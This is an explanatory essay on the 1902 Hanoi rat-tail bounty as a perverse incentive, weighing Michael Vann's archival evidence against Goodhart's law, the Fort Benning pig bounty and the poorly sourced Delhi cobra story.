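# The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre of 1902 as a Case of Perverse Incentives

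## The rat hunt in Hanoi, 1902

The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre, or Great Hanoi Rat Hunt, was a 1902 campaign in which the French colonial administration of Hanoi tried to rid the city of rats because it feared bubonic plague. The administration first hired Vietnamese workers to kill rats in the sewers. It also offered residents a fixed bounty for each rat killed and accepted a tail as proof. Residents turned in thousands of tails, but some had cut them from living rats and let the animals go. Others bred rats for their tails or brought rats in from elsewhere in northern Vietnam, and the administration eventually ended the bounty.

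Economists call such a payment a perverse incentive, meaning a reward that leads people to act against its purpose. A cobra effect is a perverse incentive that makes the original problem worse. The name comes from a story about British-ruled Delhi that the finance professor Vikas Mehrotra told on the Freakonomics podcast in 2012. In the story, a British official puts a bounty on cobras, residents farm cobras to collect it, the official cancels the bounty, and the farmers release their worthless snakes into the city. If people in Hanoi had bred rats in cages and the number in the sewers had stayed the same, the bounty would have been a perverse incentive that wasted money, but not a cobra effect.

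The modern account of the Hanoi rat hunt comes from one historian, Michael Vann of California State University, Sacramento. In 1995, Vann found a file of daily kill figures in a French colonial archive. He published an article on the campaign in 2003 and retold the story in 2018 as a graphic history with the artist Liz Clarke.

### The divided city and its sewers

The French took Hanoi in the 1880s and immediately began to rebuild it, pulling down temples and pagodas to make room for straight avenues, government offices and villas. The older town of 36 streets, known as the Old Quarter, stayed Vietnamese and Chinese. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (2020), an interview named after the book, Vann told the China scholar Ivan Franceschini that about 90 percent of the population lived in the Old Quarter, on a third of the city's land. The remaining 10 percent lived in the French Quarter and a district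 of offices and barracks to its west, which together took up the other two thirds. By those figures, the Old Quarter was about eighteen times as densely populated as the rest of Hanoi.

The rebuilding of Hanoi was well under way before Paul Doumer, a former French finance minister, became Governor-General of Indochina in 1897, though popular accounts tend to credit him with it. In December 1895 a local newspaper, *L'Extrême-Orient*, compared much of the city to a vast building site, in an article that entreprises-coloniales.fr's *Hanoï Urbanisme, architecture, transformations* (2021) reprints. Gangs of labourers were cutting new streets and filling in ponds. The city had dispossessed landowners to make way for a boulevard, and workmen had just closed the trenches for water pipes along the rue du Riz.

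Doumer added scale and a political purpose. He made Hanoi the capital of French Indochina, the territory that is now Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, and wanted the city, including its drains, to display French civilisation. According to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*, a popular history of the episode, his government laid more than nine miles of sewers.

Most of the benefit went to the French. Their villas had running water and flush toilets, while most people in the Old Quarter fetched water from public fountains and relied on collectors who carried human waste away in buckets before dawn. Vann told Franceschini that the Old Quarter had gutter drains and no proper sewers, while Saigoneer describes a smaller and dirtier sewer network there, which backed up in the rainy season and flooded the streets with sewage. The colonial authorities had justified the renovation as a fight against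 disease, and Vann grants that it helped against cholera, which French troops had brought to Hanoi from Algeria.

In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), Vann explains that brown rats reached Hanoi as stowaways on ships from China and bred in the new sewers, where they had no predators. The villas' modern plumbing connected them to these sewers, and French residents began to report rats that had climbed the outflow pipes and come up through the toilet. Houses in the Old Quarter used buckets instead, so rats could not enter them this way.

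### Why officials feared the rats

Rats in the bathroom were alarming in 1902 because of the third plague pandemic, a wave of bubonic plague that had started in Yunnan, China, in 1855. It killed more than 80,000 people in Guangzhou without attracting much notice abroad. When it reached British Hong Kong in the mid-1890s, journalists with access to telegraph cables made it world news. From there it spread to India, Manila, Honolulu and San Francisco. In Honolulu the authorities set fire to the homes of infected people, lost control of the flames and burned down Chinatown.

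Researchers had only recently discovered what caused plague and how it spread. Alexandre Yersin, a Swiss-born bacteriologist, went to Hong Kong for the French government and the Pasteur Institute in 1894. The British denied him a laboratory, so he built a hut of wood and thatch, bribed the morgue guards for samples from the dead, and found the plague bacillus in them. Bacteriologists later named it *Yersinia pestis*. In 1898 the French researcher Paul-Louis Simond, working in British India, identified the role of rats and their fleas in spreading the disease. A flea that has fed on an infected rat can carry the bacillus to another rat or to a person. British scientists were slow to accept this. Vann attributes their reluctance partly to embarrassment that a Frenchman had made the discovery in a British colony.

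Officials in Hanoi had no such reluctance, and Yersin was in the city because Doumer had ordered him there in 1902 to found a medical school. Yersin and other doctors there worried that steamships from southern China would bring plague. If rats carried the fleas that spread plague, then killing rats was a way to protect people. This was a very new idea for a city government to act on.

Vann's interviews differ on whether plague had already arrived when the government acted. Vann told Gilbert that officials wanted to prevent an epidemic they feared was coming. In Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, an interview first published in 2019, Vann describes plague breaking out in French homes before the government reacted. He adds that the colonists thought of plague as a disease of the conquered population, so cases in the French Quarter were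 humiliating as well as dangerous. French health experts also blamed Chinese migrants for carrying plague.

### From hired rat-catchers to an open bounty

The campaign began in the spring of 1902, when the administration sent Vietnamese workers down into the sewers to kill rats. They had to wade through human waste after animals that might be carrying plague. For the first days the daily returns list a few hundred dead rats. The numbers then climbed quickly. Reading from the file for Freakonomics, Vann gave 7,442 for May 19 and 20,114 for June 12, the highest total for any day. (Saigoneer's popular history has 20,112 rats on June 21.)

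Even at that rate, the hunters could not keep up with the rats' breeding. A single pair produces 35 to 70 offspring a year, according to Saigoneer. Vann told Franceschini that trouble started almost immediately, and that the sewer workers refused the job and went on strike.

With too few hunters underground, the administration offered one cent per rat to any resident who brought in proof. The date of the offer is unclear. Franceschini dates it to April 1902, after the refusal in the sewers, but Freakonomics and Saigoneer's interview both place it after the record day in June, with the hired squads at work through that day. The high totals of May and June may therefore count rats that paid workers killed underground, tails that residents handed in, or both.

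The bounty required proof of each kill, but officials did not want thousands of possibly infected carcasses piling up at city hall in the middle of Hanoi, so they told the rat-catchers to bring only the tails. In most versions of the story, residents delivered the tails to city hall or a municipal office, though Vann told Franceschini that they took them to the police station.

Residents delivered thousands of tails, and officials at first believed the bounty was reducing the rat population. But according to Saigoneer, neither the rat population nor the number of plague cases fell noticeably over the following weeks.

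Then people began to see live rats without tails. Vann told Gilbert that the sightings were just outside Hanoi, while in Saigoneer's interview the animals were hobbling around the city itself. The explanation in both cases was that some catchers were trapping rats, cutting off the tails to sell, and releasing the animals, which were then free to breed. This practice is referred to here as clip and release.

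Smugglers and brothels operated in villages just outside Hanoi's city limits. A health official inspecting one of these villages found a rat farm, according to Vann's account on Freakonomics. The villagers were raising rats, cutting off their tails and carrying the tails into the city to collect the bounty. Elsewhere, Vann mentions farms in several suburban villages.

The officials also uncovered a rat trade that reached across Tonkin, the French name for northern Vietnam. Vann described it to Franceschini as a smuggling network that brought rats and other rodents into Hanoi from all over the region, and to Gilbert as a black market for getting tails to the city. The administration was now paying for animals that had never lived in Hanoi's sewers. Live rats from the provinces could even have added to the city's rat population, if any escaped or a seller cut off their tails and released them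 on arrival.

Vann estimates that all this came to light about three months into the scheme. The administration stopped paying. The recorded daily totals fell from thousands to hundreds and then to a few dozen, and the last sheet, from July, lists no rats killed. Vann told Saigoneer that the French were furious at being outwitted and at having spent money on a scheme that was increasing the number of rats in Hanoi. He gives no count of living rats to support the claim of an increase, but the farms in the suburbs and the surviving tailless rats make it easy to see why officials would have believed it.

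### Isolation, fire and protest

After the bounty failed, the French authorities isolated the sick in lazarettes (quarantine hospitals), burned the belongings and often the homes of the infected, and seized the bodies of the dead. The fires were partly aimed at rats. In one case Vann described to Saigoneer, officials surrounded a house with a pit of lye, a caustic chemical, and burning rats ran out when they set the house on fire.

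Unlike the bounty, these measures did not need the residents' cooperation, and a colonial government could impose them without worrying about voters. They caused far more anger. Demonstrations broke out across the city, and Vann pieced together the protesters' grievances from police reports. People objected to losing their homes, and at least as strongly to not getting back the bodies of their relatives, because without a burial a family could not properly honour the dead as ancestors. The protesters could also see that the authorities did not burn down French houses when plague struck there.

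Written records from the Vietnamese residents are scarce, so police reports, though an odd source, help to show what they thought. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Vann and Clarke reprint what they can, including letters from inhabitants of Hanoi to the Governor-General and nationalist poems.

Vann told Franceschini in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic that the harsh measures worked better than the rat hunt and seem to have weakened the epidemic, though Vann was unhappy with the political implications. The measures did not end the plague. Another outbreak began in 1906, and Saigoneer puts the deaths at at least 263, most of them Vietnamese.

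## Why paying for tails did not mean fewer rats

The officials paid for tails to reduce plague. They assumed that payment would bring in tails, that each tail meant a dead rat, that each dead rat left Hanoi with one rat fewer, and that fewer rats meant less plague.

The payment brought in tails, but a tail did not prove that a rat was dead. Rats can live without their tails, and some people clipped the tails and released the rats. Some tails may not have come from rats at all. The smugglers Vann described to Franceschini also brought in other rodents, and a clerk counting thousands of tails could easily have missed the difference.

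Because of farming and smuggling, Hanoi paid for dead rats without reducing its own rat population. Farmed rats were bred for the bounty, so killing them did not reduce the number in the sewers. Killing a rat from the provinces helped a village there at Hanoi's expense. Inspecting whole carcasses instead of tails would not have prevented these wasted payments.

Honest hunting could fail at the same point, because rats replace their dead quickly. Saigoneer gives a range of 35 to 70 young a year for each pair. If every pair in the city bred at that rate, a population of 200,000 to 400,000 adults, depending on the birth rate, would produce about 19,000 young a day, almost as many as the hunters killed on their best day. Many of those young would normally starve, but killing some of the adults leaves more food for the rest, so more of the young survive.

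Simond had good scientific evidence linking rats to plague, but killing rats was not a safe way to act on it. Fleas leave a rat when it dies and move to another host, so people who kill infected rats without killing the fleas can increase their own risk of catching plague.

### Goodhart's law

The tails were a countable proxy for what the officials wanted, which was fewer rats. The best-known statement about how proxies fail comes from a paper on British monetary management that Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, presented at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." For instance, a central bank might notice that one kind of money rises and falls with spending. If it restricts that kind of money to restrain spending, banks and borrowers turn to other kinds,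 and the pattern disappears. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers, and one of its bibliographies lists Goodhart's paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

Most people now quote a shorter version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Parker, Parsons and Azevedo's glossary entry for researchers, *Goodhart’s Law*, traces it to page 308 of Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about audits of British universities.

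Strathern's wording suits Hanoi better than Goodhart's. Goodhart was writing about a pattern that someone had already observed, but the officials in Hanoi had no earlier figures on tails and rat numbers. They assumed that each tail came from a dead rat, which was reasonable until they started paying for tails.

Neither wording explains how the measure goes wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways it can in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They imagine a regulator who cannot observe a goal directly and so acts on a metric.

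In the regressional type, the metric is the goal plus some random error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of rational agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In Hanoi, a tail from a rat that had already died of plague earned as much as one from a healthy rat.

In the extremal type, the metric reaches values at which its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Tail counts could fail in a similar way, because once catchers had taken the easy rats from the sewers, further tails were more likely to come from somewhere else.

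In the causal type, the regulator's action breaks the relationship between the metric and the goal. A teacher who wants pupils to learn but raises their grades by altering the grade book changes only the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

The adversarial type involves other people with goals of their own, and Hanoi belongs here. Sometimes these people already wanted something that conflicts with the regulator's goal. In Hanoi, however, nobody had any use for rat tails until the administration offered money for them. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term cobra effect for cases in which the regulator's own incentive creates the conflict, and they write the change as an equation:

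*new goal of the agent = old goal of the agent + regulator's metric*

A resident of Hanoi went on wanting whatever he or she had wanted before, and now also wanted tails.

Manheim and Garrabrant then divide cobra effects into two kinds. In a "normal" cobra effect, the agent changes something that influences the metric but that the regulator had ignored, often because it had never varied. Before 1902, presumably no one bred rats in cages around Hanoi, cut tails from living rats, or carried rats in from the provinces, so officials had no reason to allow for these responses. All three are normal cobra effects. Cutting off rats' tails and releasing the animals is also a very clear case of metric manipulation, because it increases the number of tails without changing the number of rats.

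In a "non-causal" cobra effect, the agent only chooses among existing options, but picks whichever scores best on the metric. A catcher who killed rats already living in Hanoi wherever they were easiest to catch, and ignored the sewers beneath the villas, would have earned the bounty honestly but done little about the rats in French bathrooms.

For Manheim and Garrabrant, a cobra effect need not make the original problem worse, as long as the metric diverges from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They model statistical gaps between measure and goal, not cheating, and prove that harm depends on how common very large gaps are. The distinction still fits Hanoi, where a farmer who released his rats made a useless bounty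 harmful.

### When a rat farm pays

A hypothetical example shows why someone would breed rats. The bounty was one cent a tail, and the piastre, the currency of French Indochina, was worth 100 cents. A hunter who catches and kills ten rats earns 10 cents once. If a neighbour catches ten rats but keeps them as five breeding pairs, each producing 35 to 70 young a year, the neighbour gets 175 to 350 tails in a year, worth 1.75 to 3.50 piastres before the cost of feed.

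Whether that is a profit depends on costs. Let *p* be the bounty, *n* the number of young per pair whose tails the farmer can sell in a year, *c* the cost of raising one of them, and *F* the yearly cost of keeping the pair. Farming pays when

*n* × (*p* − *c*) > *F*, or equivalently *p* > *c* + *F*/*n*.

Farming rats for the bounty is profitable only if the bounty exceeds the full cost of producing a tail, including a share of the parents' upkeep. At one cent a tail, a farmer could spend no more than 35 to 70 cents a year on each pair and its young. That is very little, but Unintended Consequences' *The Cobra Effect Redesigned (Examples & Antidotes)*, a blog post about repairing failed bounties, points out that rats can live on garbage and breed at six weeks. The farmer's time probably cost more than the food. Earning one piastre a month would take 100 tails, and therefore about 17 to 34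 breeding pairs.

The farmer also needed the bounty to last. In the roughly three months before officials discovered the fraud, the five pairs would produce about 44 to 88 young, so the farm would still bring in more than four times what the hunter earned, provided the clerks accepted the tails of young rats.

A higher bounty keeps rat farming profitable even when each rat costs more to raise. The blog Unintended Consequences, drawing on Vann's 2003 article, reports that the administration raised its payment from one cent to two in 1902 and to four by 1904. At four cents, a farmer could spend four times as much on each rat as at one cent and still break even. But the blog places these increases before the switch from carcasses to tails, which is hard to reconcile with a tail bounty that ended in the summer of 1902.

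### Why would a hunter free a rat?

The usual explanation of clip and release, that catchers let the rats go so they would breed and supply more tails, does not work well for a hunter acting alone. Saigoneer gives this explanation, and so does *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), an AI safety paper that uses Hanoi as an example of Goodhart's law.

A rat has one tail, so a hunter can collect the bounty on it only once. After that, the hunter can profit from the animal only through its young, which anyone in Hanoi may catch. Suppose a thousand people hunt in the same sewers with equal success, and one of them releases a female after cutting off her tail. She bears 35 to 70 young in a year. Even if the hunters catch all of them, the one who released her can expect to earn less than a tenth of a cent from them, and the other 999 get the rest. A rat farmer, by contrast,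 owns the litters and keeps the whole gain.

A gang that had a stretch of sewer to itself would have caught more of the young of the rats it released. Some catchers may not have cared about future tails and let the rats go to avoid having to dispose of the bodies. Others may have enjoyed fooling the French.

Some of the tailless rats that people saw may have been breeding stock that had escaped from farms. A rat without a tail can still breed, so a farmer could sell the parents' tails on the first day and go on raising their litters. In the example above, the farmer would have earned the same 10 cents as the hunter and still had the farm's whole yield to come. Vann told Franceschini that people farmed rats, cut off their tails and then let them go to breed.

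### Could better terms have saved the bounty?

The administration could have changed what it paid for, or how much it paid. The table compares three such repairs.

| Repair | Clip and release | Farming | Rats from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only for whole carcasses | Stops it | Does not stop it | Makes transport harder, but does not stop it |
| Pay a lower price | Makes it less rewarding | Stops it if raising a rat costs more than the bounty | Stops it if catching and carrying a rat costs more than the bounty |
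| Pay for a fall in the surveyed number of living rats | Removes the reward | Removes the reward | Removes the reward |

Paying for whole carcasses instead of tails would have been the simplest change, and according to Unintended Consequences the administration had originally asked for carcasses. Officials could have collected and burned them outside the city to keep plague away from city hall, but rat farmers could still have killed their rats and handed in the carcasses.

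A lower price must be less than the cost of raising a rat, or people will farm them, and more than the cost of catching a wild one, or people will stop hunting. Such a price may exist at first. But wild rats become harder to catch as they become scarcer, while a caged rat costs the same to raise. At some point hunting costs more than farming, and then any price that attracts hunters also attracts farmers. Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams (2017), in *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities*, describe a similar difficulty with other bounties: low payments have often failed to make people hunt more, while payments high enough to outweigh the risk of punishment have often led to fraud or farming.

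Unintended Consequences suggests limiting how long the bounty runs instead of how much it pays. The city would offer a bounty for two weeks, switch to paid workers with poison and traps, wait a couple of months, and then offer another two-week bounty. Two weeks is too short to raise a litter, but people could still cut tails off living rats or bring in a cartload of rats from the next province.

Paying for a measured fall in the number of living rats comes closest to paying for what the officials wanted, but it is also the hardest to carry out. No catcher could prove that he had caused the fall, so the city would have to pay a whole street or district, and each resident would be tempted to leave the work to the neighbours. Residents could also manipulate the survey by clearing rats only from the places where inspectors counted, or by attracting rats there before the first count so that later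 counts looked better.

Stricter terms can also deter honest hunters. From April 2022 to March 2024, Alberta, Canada, offered $75 per set of wild pig ears, but only to approved trappers and only under a scheme for trapping whole groups. CTV News' *Wild boar bounty ends in four Alberta municipalities with zero submissions* reports that nobody claimed any money. The strict terms may not have been the only reason, since only four municipalities took part.

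### The pigs of Fort Benning

Hanoi's officials could count tails but had no count of living rats. Researchers from Auburn University had both kinds of figures for wild pigs at Fort Benning, a large army base on the border of Georgia and Alabama. The pigs were digging up the base and damaging military equipment, and in June 2007 the base began paying hunters for pig tails, hoping to eradicate the animals. Ditchkoff and colleagues report that the bounty started at $25 a tail and rose to $40 in January 2008, after hunters complained about the price of fuel. Popular accounts, including Freakonomics, give it as $40.

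The researchers were already photographing pigs for another project when the bounty began. They worked in two areas of about 36 square kilometres each, with 24 to 27 camera sites per area. They put out corn, set the cameras to take a picture every three minutes, and estimated the number of pigs with a statistical model that allows for animals the cameras miss. Between July 2007 and February 2008 they ran five surveys in the southern area and eight in the northern one, collecting about 875,000 pictures.

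The estimated density more than doubled in the southern area, from 1.52 to 3.52 pigs per square kilometre, and rose from 1.58 to 1.95 in the northern area. The southern increase is far larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, but the northern one is not, so the population there may not have grown. Over the same months, hunters across the base turned in 1,138 tails, and the programme cost $57,296 in bounties, traps and bait, or about $50 a pig.

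The number of tails probably overstates the bounty's effect. Before the bounty, hunters on the base had killed an average of 939 pigs a year without payment, and the population had stayed roughly stable. A bounty reduces a population only if it adds to the deaths that would have happened anyway, and many of these hunters were probably shooting pigs that they or someone else would have shot without the money.

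That explains why the pig population did not fall. It most likely grew because the pigs had more to eat. The base gave hunters corn and cafeteria leftovers to use as bait, and they scattered 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of slop. Rob Holtfreter, who ran the fieldwork, told Freakonomics that hunters might shoot three or four pigs from a group of 15 or 20 while the others ate well and learned to recognise the sound of tyres on gravel. A severe drought was also easing, and the oaks produced an unusually large crop of acorns. In the south, the number of young per adult female rose from about one to more than three.

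The base allowed baiting, trapping and night hunting in the southern area but banned all three in the northern one. If the bait was feeding the pigs, that would explain the faster growth in the south. But the south was also mostly hardwood forest in river bottoms, and the north mostly pine, so the southern pigs may have had more acorns. The southern population had also started from an unusually low density, 2.74 in 2006, so some of the growth may have been a recovery. Finally, the bounty applied to the whole base, so the researchers had no bounty-free area for comparison and could not show that the bounty caused the increase that occurred during it.

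Ditchkoff and colleagues also suspect that hunters went for large males as trophies. Adult males made up 45 percent of the pigs killed in the southern area, and since one male can mate with many females, shooting males does little to slow a population's growth. This would be a non-causal cobra effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because the hunters would have killed the wrong pigs without committing any fraud. The evidence that hunters favored males is weak, because 43 of the 78 pigs killed in that area were female.

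There was probably some fraud as well. Holtfreter told Freakonomics that hunters had reported killing 30 pigs on a sandy hilltop where the army drove tanks, which he did not believe. A local meat processor said people had called to ask for spare tails, and the owner of another business had heard of hunters who wanted to buy them from a pig farm, where a piglet cost $5 or $10. The base's wildlife office had no record of any cheating, and most people Freakonomics interviewed thought it was not widespread. Fraud could explain why the base paid for more pigs than hunters had killed there, but not why the cameras recorded more living ones. The 70 tons of food may well have contributed to that increase.

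## How well the story is documented, compared with the Delhi cobras

The evidence for the Hanoi rat hunt consists of a file of daily kill figures, some French reports and memoirs that help explain them, and Michael Vann's account based on these sources. Nobody counted the living rats the way the Auburn researchers counted pigs.

### The file in Aix-en-Provence

Vann opened the file in the spring of 1995, while working in the French overseas archives in Aix-en-Provence on a doctoral thesis about Hanoi. He told Gilbert that tax and road-building papers had begun to bore him, so he used part of his daily allowance of ten files on titles that sounded interesting. The file, titled "Destruction of animals in the city," held between 100 and 120 copies of a printed form, each giving one day's total of dead rats for the first and second arrondissements, or city districts. The forms run from March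 or April 1902 to July, with roughly one for each day of the campaign.

Vann told Franceschini that nothing in the file explained the figures. He searched medical records and memoirs in Aix, Marseille, Paris and Hanoi for an explanation, and took about six years to work out how residents had outwitted the French. According to the podcast site New Books Network, the research first became a section of his dissertation. The 2003 article, *Of Rats, Rice, and Race*, followed.

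Vann and Clarke's book reprints some of the evidence, including the central police commissioner's returns on the destruction of animals, a doctor's report on deaths in Hanoi in 1903, a history of plague in Indochina by a Dr. Ortholan, and Claude Bourrin's memoirs covering 1898 to 1908. French officials and settlers wrote most of what survives about the campaign, and some had an audience to impress. The doctors Gaide and Bodet, for example, wrote *La peste en Indochine* (1930) for the 1931 Colonial Exhibition in Paris. In *仏領インドシナにおける植民地医療・公衆衛生の展開*, a doctoral thesis on public health in French Indochina, 北田 (2024) warns that colonial administrators wrote official papers partly to justify French rule, and that these papers reveal little about how local people received a policy.

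In Hanoi, this bias could have worked in either direction. Officials who wanted to look competent had little reason to invent a fraud that made them look foolish. But a story about locals cheating shifted blame for the failed campaign away from the people who had designed it.

Gilbert, Franceschini, Freakonomics and Saigoneer all got the story from Vann, so their accounts do not independently confirm it. In these interviews, Vann never names the health official who found a rat farm, the village where he found it, or the report in which he described it. But Vann did not shape the story to fit an economic theory. He told Franceschini that the idea of perverse incentives was new to him when Freakonomics called in 2012, nine years after he published the article.

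### Bodies or tails?

The file is good evidence that officials recorded very large numbers of dead rats. It may also be evidence about the bounty, depending on when the bounty began, but Vann's interviews conflict on that date.

If the bounty began in April, as in Franceschini's interview, the forms cover the whole scheme. Residents would have brought in hundreds of thousands of tails, officials would have discovered the fraud after about three months, and the totals would have dropped to zero in July because the payments had stopped. This account fits the file very well, except that on Freakonomics Vann credited the same totals to exterminators the French had hired to work in the sewers.

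In the Freakonomics and Saigoneer versions, the bounty began after the record day in June. On Freakonomics, the health official finds the rat farm "a few months later," which can hardly be before August, and the file had ended by then. If these versions are right, the fall to zero in July had nothing to do with the discovery of the farms, and the forms contain little or no information about the bounty.

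Vann's 2003 article draws on a June 9 report that supports the later date. In it, the Resident-Superior of Tonkin, the senior French official in northern Vietnam, described complaints from French residents who kept meeting rat-catchers climbing out of manholes, covered in filth and carrying hundreds of bloody rats. So the squads were still working in the sewers three days before the record, and bringing up whole animals. A Dr. Serez apparently reported in July that workers were striking for higher wages. A strike that month could explain the collapse in the totals without any fraud.

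The two schemes may also have overlapped. Saigoneer writes that the French "extended" a one-cent bounty to everyone in the city, which suggests that the hired squads were already earning it. If so, the police commissioner's forms could be a single tally of everything the administration paid for, with bodies from the squads and tails from the public.

The reported payment also varies. Vann told Gilbert it was about a penny a tail and told Franceschini it was "a few cents." A rate that rose over time would explain both figures. The blog Unintended Consequences reports that the administration was still paying in 1904. If so, it may have stopped buying tails from the public in 1902 but kept paying catchers for carcasses, or it may have started again when more people fell ill with plague.

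### How many rats?

Sources give the record as either 20,114 rats on June 12 or 20,112 on June 21. A copying error seems more likely than two real entries, because the totals differ by only two rats and the dates by the order of two digits. The discrepancy affects little else in the story. The later date comes from Saigoneer's popular history, which relies on an article by Shay Maunz for Atlas Obscura.

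Some retellings give a total of 55 million rats for the whole campaign, which cannot be correct. Even at the record rate of 20,114 a day, the hunters would have needed about seven and a half years to kill that many. The run of eight daily totals that Vann read out on Freakonomics averages about 9,000. Two months at that rate would give a more realistic total of roughly 550,000, in line with the "hundreds of thousands" that Vann usually mentions. That is one hundredth of 55 million, so perhaps someone misplaced a decimal point.

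Half a million rats is still a surprisingly large number. Hong Kong greatly increased its force of rat-catchers early in 1902, and they destroyed 117,839 rats that year. Two districts of Hanoi would have passed that figure in about two weeks. Vann told Franceschini that the daily count was "really a best guess," like the figures for the city's population and plague cases, and that readers should treat all French colonial statistics skeptically. The clerks may have padded the totals, or the catchers may have brought in rats from far outside the two districts.

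Rat farms cannot explain totals of this size. If each pair produced 35 to 70 young a year, supplying 9,000 tails a day would have required about 47,000 to 94,000 breeding pairs. Farms may have existed but supplied only a small share of the tails. A health official's discovery of a rat farm is good evidence of fraud, but it does not show how common the fraud was.

### Did the bounty increase the number of rats?

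Vann is consistent about the fraud. He mentions rat farms in all four interviews, and sightings of tailless rats and the trade with the provinces in two each. These and the payments are the best-supported parts of the story, although they rest on one historian's reading of the archives.

The claim that the bounty left Hanoi with more rats is much weaker. No survey supports it, and the Saigoneer article where Vann makes the claim also reports no noticeable change in the number of rats. A living rat without a tail does not prove that the city had more rats than before. Vann also does not describe farmers releasing their rats when the payments ended, which is how the problem gets worse in the Delhi story. The evidence from Hanoi therefore supports a perverse incentive but does not prove a cobra effect.

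Plague statistics cannot show what effect the bounty had without a reliable count from before it began, and Vann's interviews conflict on whether plague had reached the city by then. The figures usually given for 1903 are 159 cases and 110 deaths. Six of the patients were French, and two of them died. French health officials recorded 263 deaths for 1906 to 1908.

The later counts are probably too low. Vietnamese families hid sick relatives because they feared the authorities, all the more because officials burned houses and seized bodies. Those measures may have reduced the spread of plague, while ships and trains could bring in infected rats at any time. Hanoi also held an international exhibition in 1902 and 1903, which brought in cargo from all over the world. Plague depends on how many rats and fleas carry the bacillus, so deaths could rise even while the number of rats fell.

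### The cobras of Delhi

The Delhi story is far less well documented. When Vikas Mehrotra told it on Freakonomics, he attributed the bounty to "the British governor, or whoever," and gave no date. The German economist Horst Siebert had coined the name "cobra effect" in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*. The Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue organisation, has since searched British newspapers and colonial records from 1868 to 1894 for the story's origin. Its *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* describes real bounties and a persistent rumour about breeding, but no actual breeder.

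In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province in southern India, began paying two annas for every venomous snake. People handed in 74 snakes that March and 425,057 the following March, and the bill for the full year came to £15,728. The government responded in May 1873 by halving the reward and limiting it to cobras. That September the *Morning Advertiser*, a British newspaper, mentioned an allegation that some people had bred cobras for the money. It added that the region had so much uncultivated scrub that the supply of snakes seemed unlimited. The Friends of Snakes Society concludes that the government cut the reward to save money. The size of the bill supports this, though the rise in the monthly count could easily have made officials suspect fraud as well.

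The rumour had grown more extravagant by December 1876, when the *Driffield Times* repeated the insinuation that Indians had reared in their back yards nine tenths of the cobras killed in Bengal. The newspaper gave the number killed there in 1875 as 82,391, so the breeders would have had to raise about 74,000.

By 1877 officials were using the idea to make policy. A Bombay government resolution rejected higher rewards on the grounds that they would "put a premium on breeding" snakes. The economic reasoning was sound, but the officials were making a prediction and cited no case of anyone breeding snakes for the reward.

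Ten years later the same government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people were breeding snakes for the reward. Its honorary secretary, H. M. Phipson, replied that this was "highly improbable." To his knowledge, cobras had never bred in captivity, and Russell's vipers were unlikely to do so outside a carefully built snake house. Phipson thought the rumour came from people who collected wild snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young were venomous. Some may also have kept pregnant saw-scaled vipers until they gave birth.

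Phipson saw little harm in captors keeping pregnant vipers until they gave birth, and the Friends of Snakes Society agrees that this was not fraud. The captors were still responding to the incentive, because they earned one reward for killing a pregnant viper at once and several more if they waited for the young. The practice would not have increased the number of wild snakes unless some escaped.

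Sir Joseph Fayrer, a leading authority on snakebite who advised the India Office in London, also dismissed the rumour. In a note of November 1891 he argued that breeding venomous snakes "would never pay" because they take so long to develop fully. But Fayrer supported bounties, and officials were using the danger of breeding as an argument against them, so he had a motive to play it down. His support for bounties therefore seems to make his view less convincing, not more, as the Friends of Snakes Society claims.

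Fayrer's reasoning has other problems. According to Phipson, people could claim rewards for newly hatched snakes, so a breeder would not have had to wait for the young to mature. Rewards also differed between provinces. Fayrer's own list from 1878 gives one anna per snake in Madras but two rupees, or 32 annas, in the North-West Provinces. Breeding might have been worth trying at the higher rate but not the lower, if anyone could get the snakes to breed. Phipson's evidence about captive snakes is therefore the better reason to doubt the story.

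None of these allegations concerns Delhi or includes the ending in which breeders release their worthless cobras. Madras halved its bounty in 1873 rather than cancelling it, so a breeder there could still have sold his snakes. The Friends of Snakes Society found no prosecution for breeding and no contemporary description of a breeding operation. Someone may still have tried it, but officials who suspected fraud and were paying out thousands of pounds had good reason to look for culprits, and a large cobra farm would probably have left some trace.

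The Hanoi story is more believable than the Delhi one, partly because rats are much easier to breed than cobras. Vann also describes a discovery on the spot, while the Indian sources contain only suspicion and hearsay. But in both places the accusation came from colonial officials or newspapers that readily believed the worst of colonised people, so the original report of the Hanoi rat farm is the most important document in the case.

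### Cobra effect or rat effect?

Vann told Freakonomics that he was "pushing for the rat effect, in lieu of the cobra effect," which would name the phenomenon after a case with archival support. The Friends of Snakes Society wants to retire the term "cobra effect." It objects that the term perpetuates a racist caricature of Indians as cunning opportunists, and that economists who repeat the story make it academically respectable. It suggests "perverse incentive" or "policy backfire" instead.

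"Rat effect" would only partly meet this objection, because the Hanoi story is also about colonised people cheating a European government. Vann tells it with sympathy for the cheats, as a case of "the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful," but others who use the term might not. "Rat effect" would also be a poor name for incentives that make a problem worse, since nobody has shown that the bounty increased the number of rats in Hanoi. The term "perverse incentive" avoids both problems.

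## How the story became a parable, and what it shows about AI

Vann told Saigoneer he had assumed that only ten colleagues would read his 2003 article. After he appeared on Freakonomics in 2012, he found economists and business journalists citing it and decided to expand it into a book.

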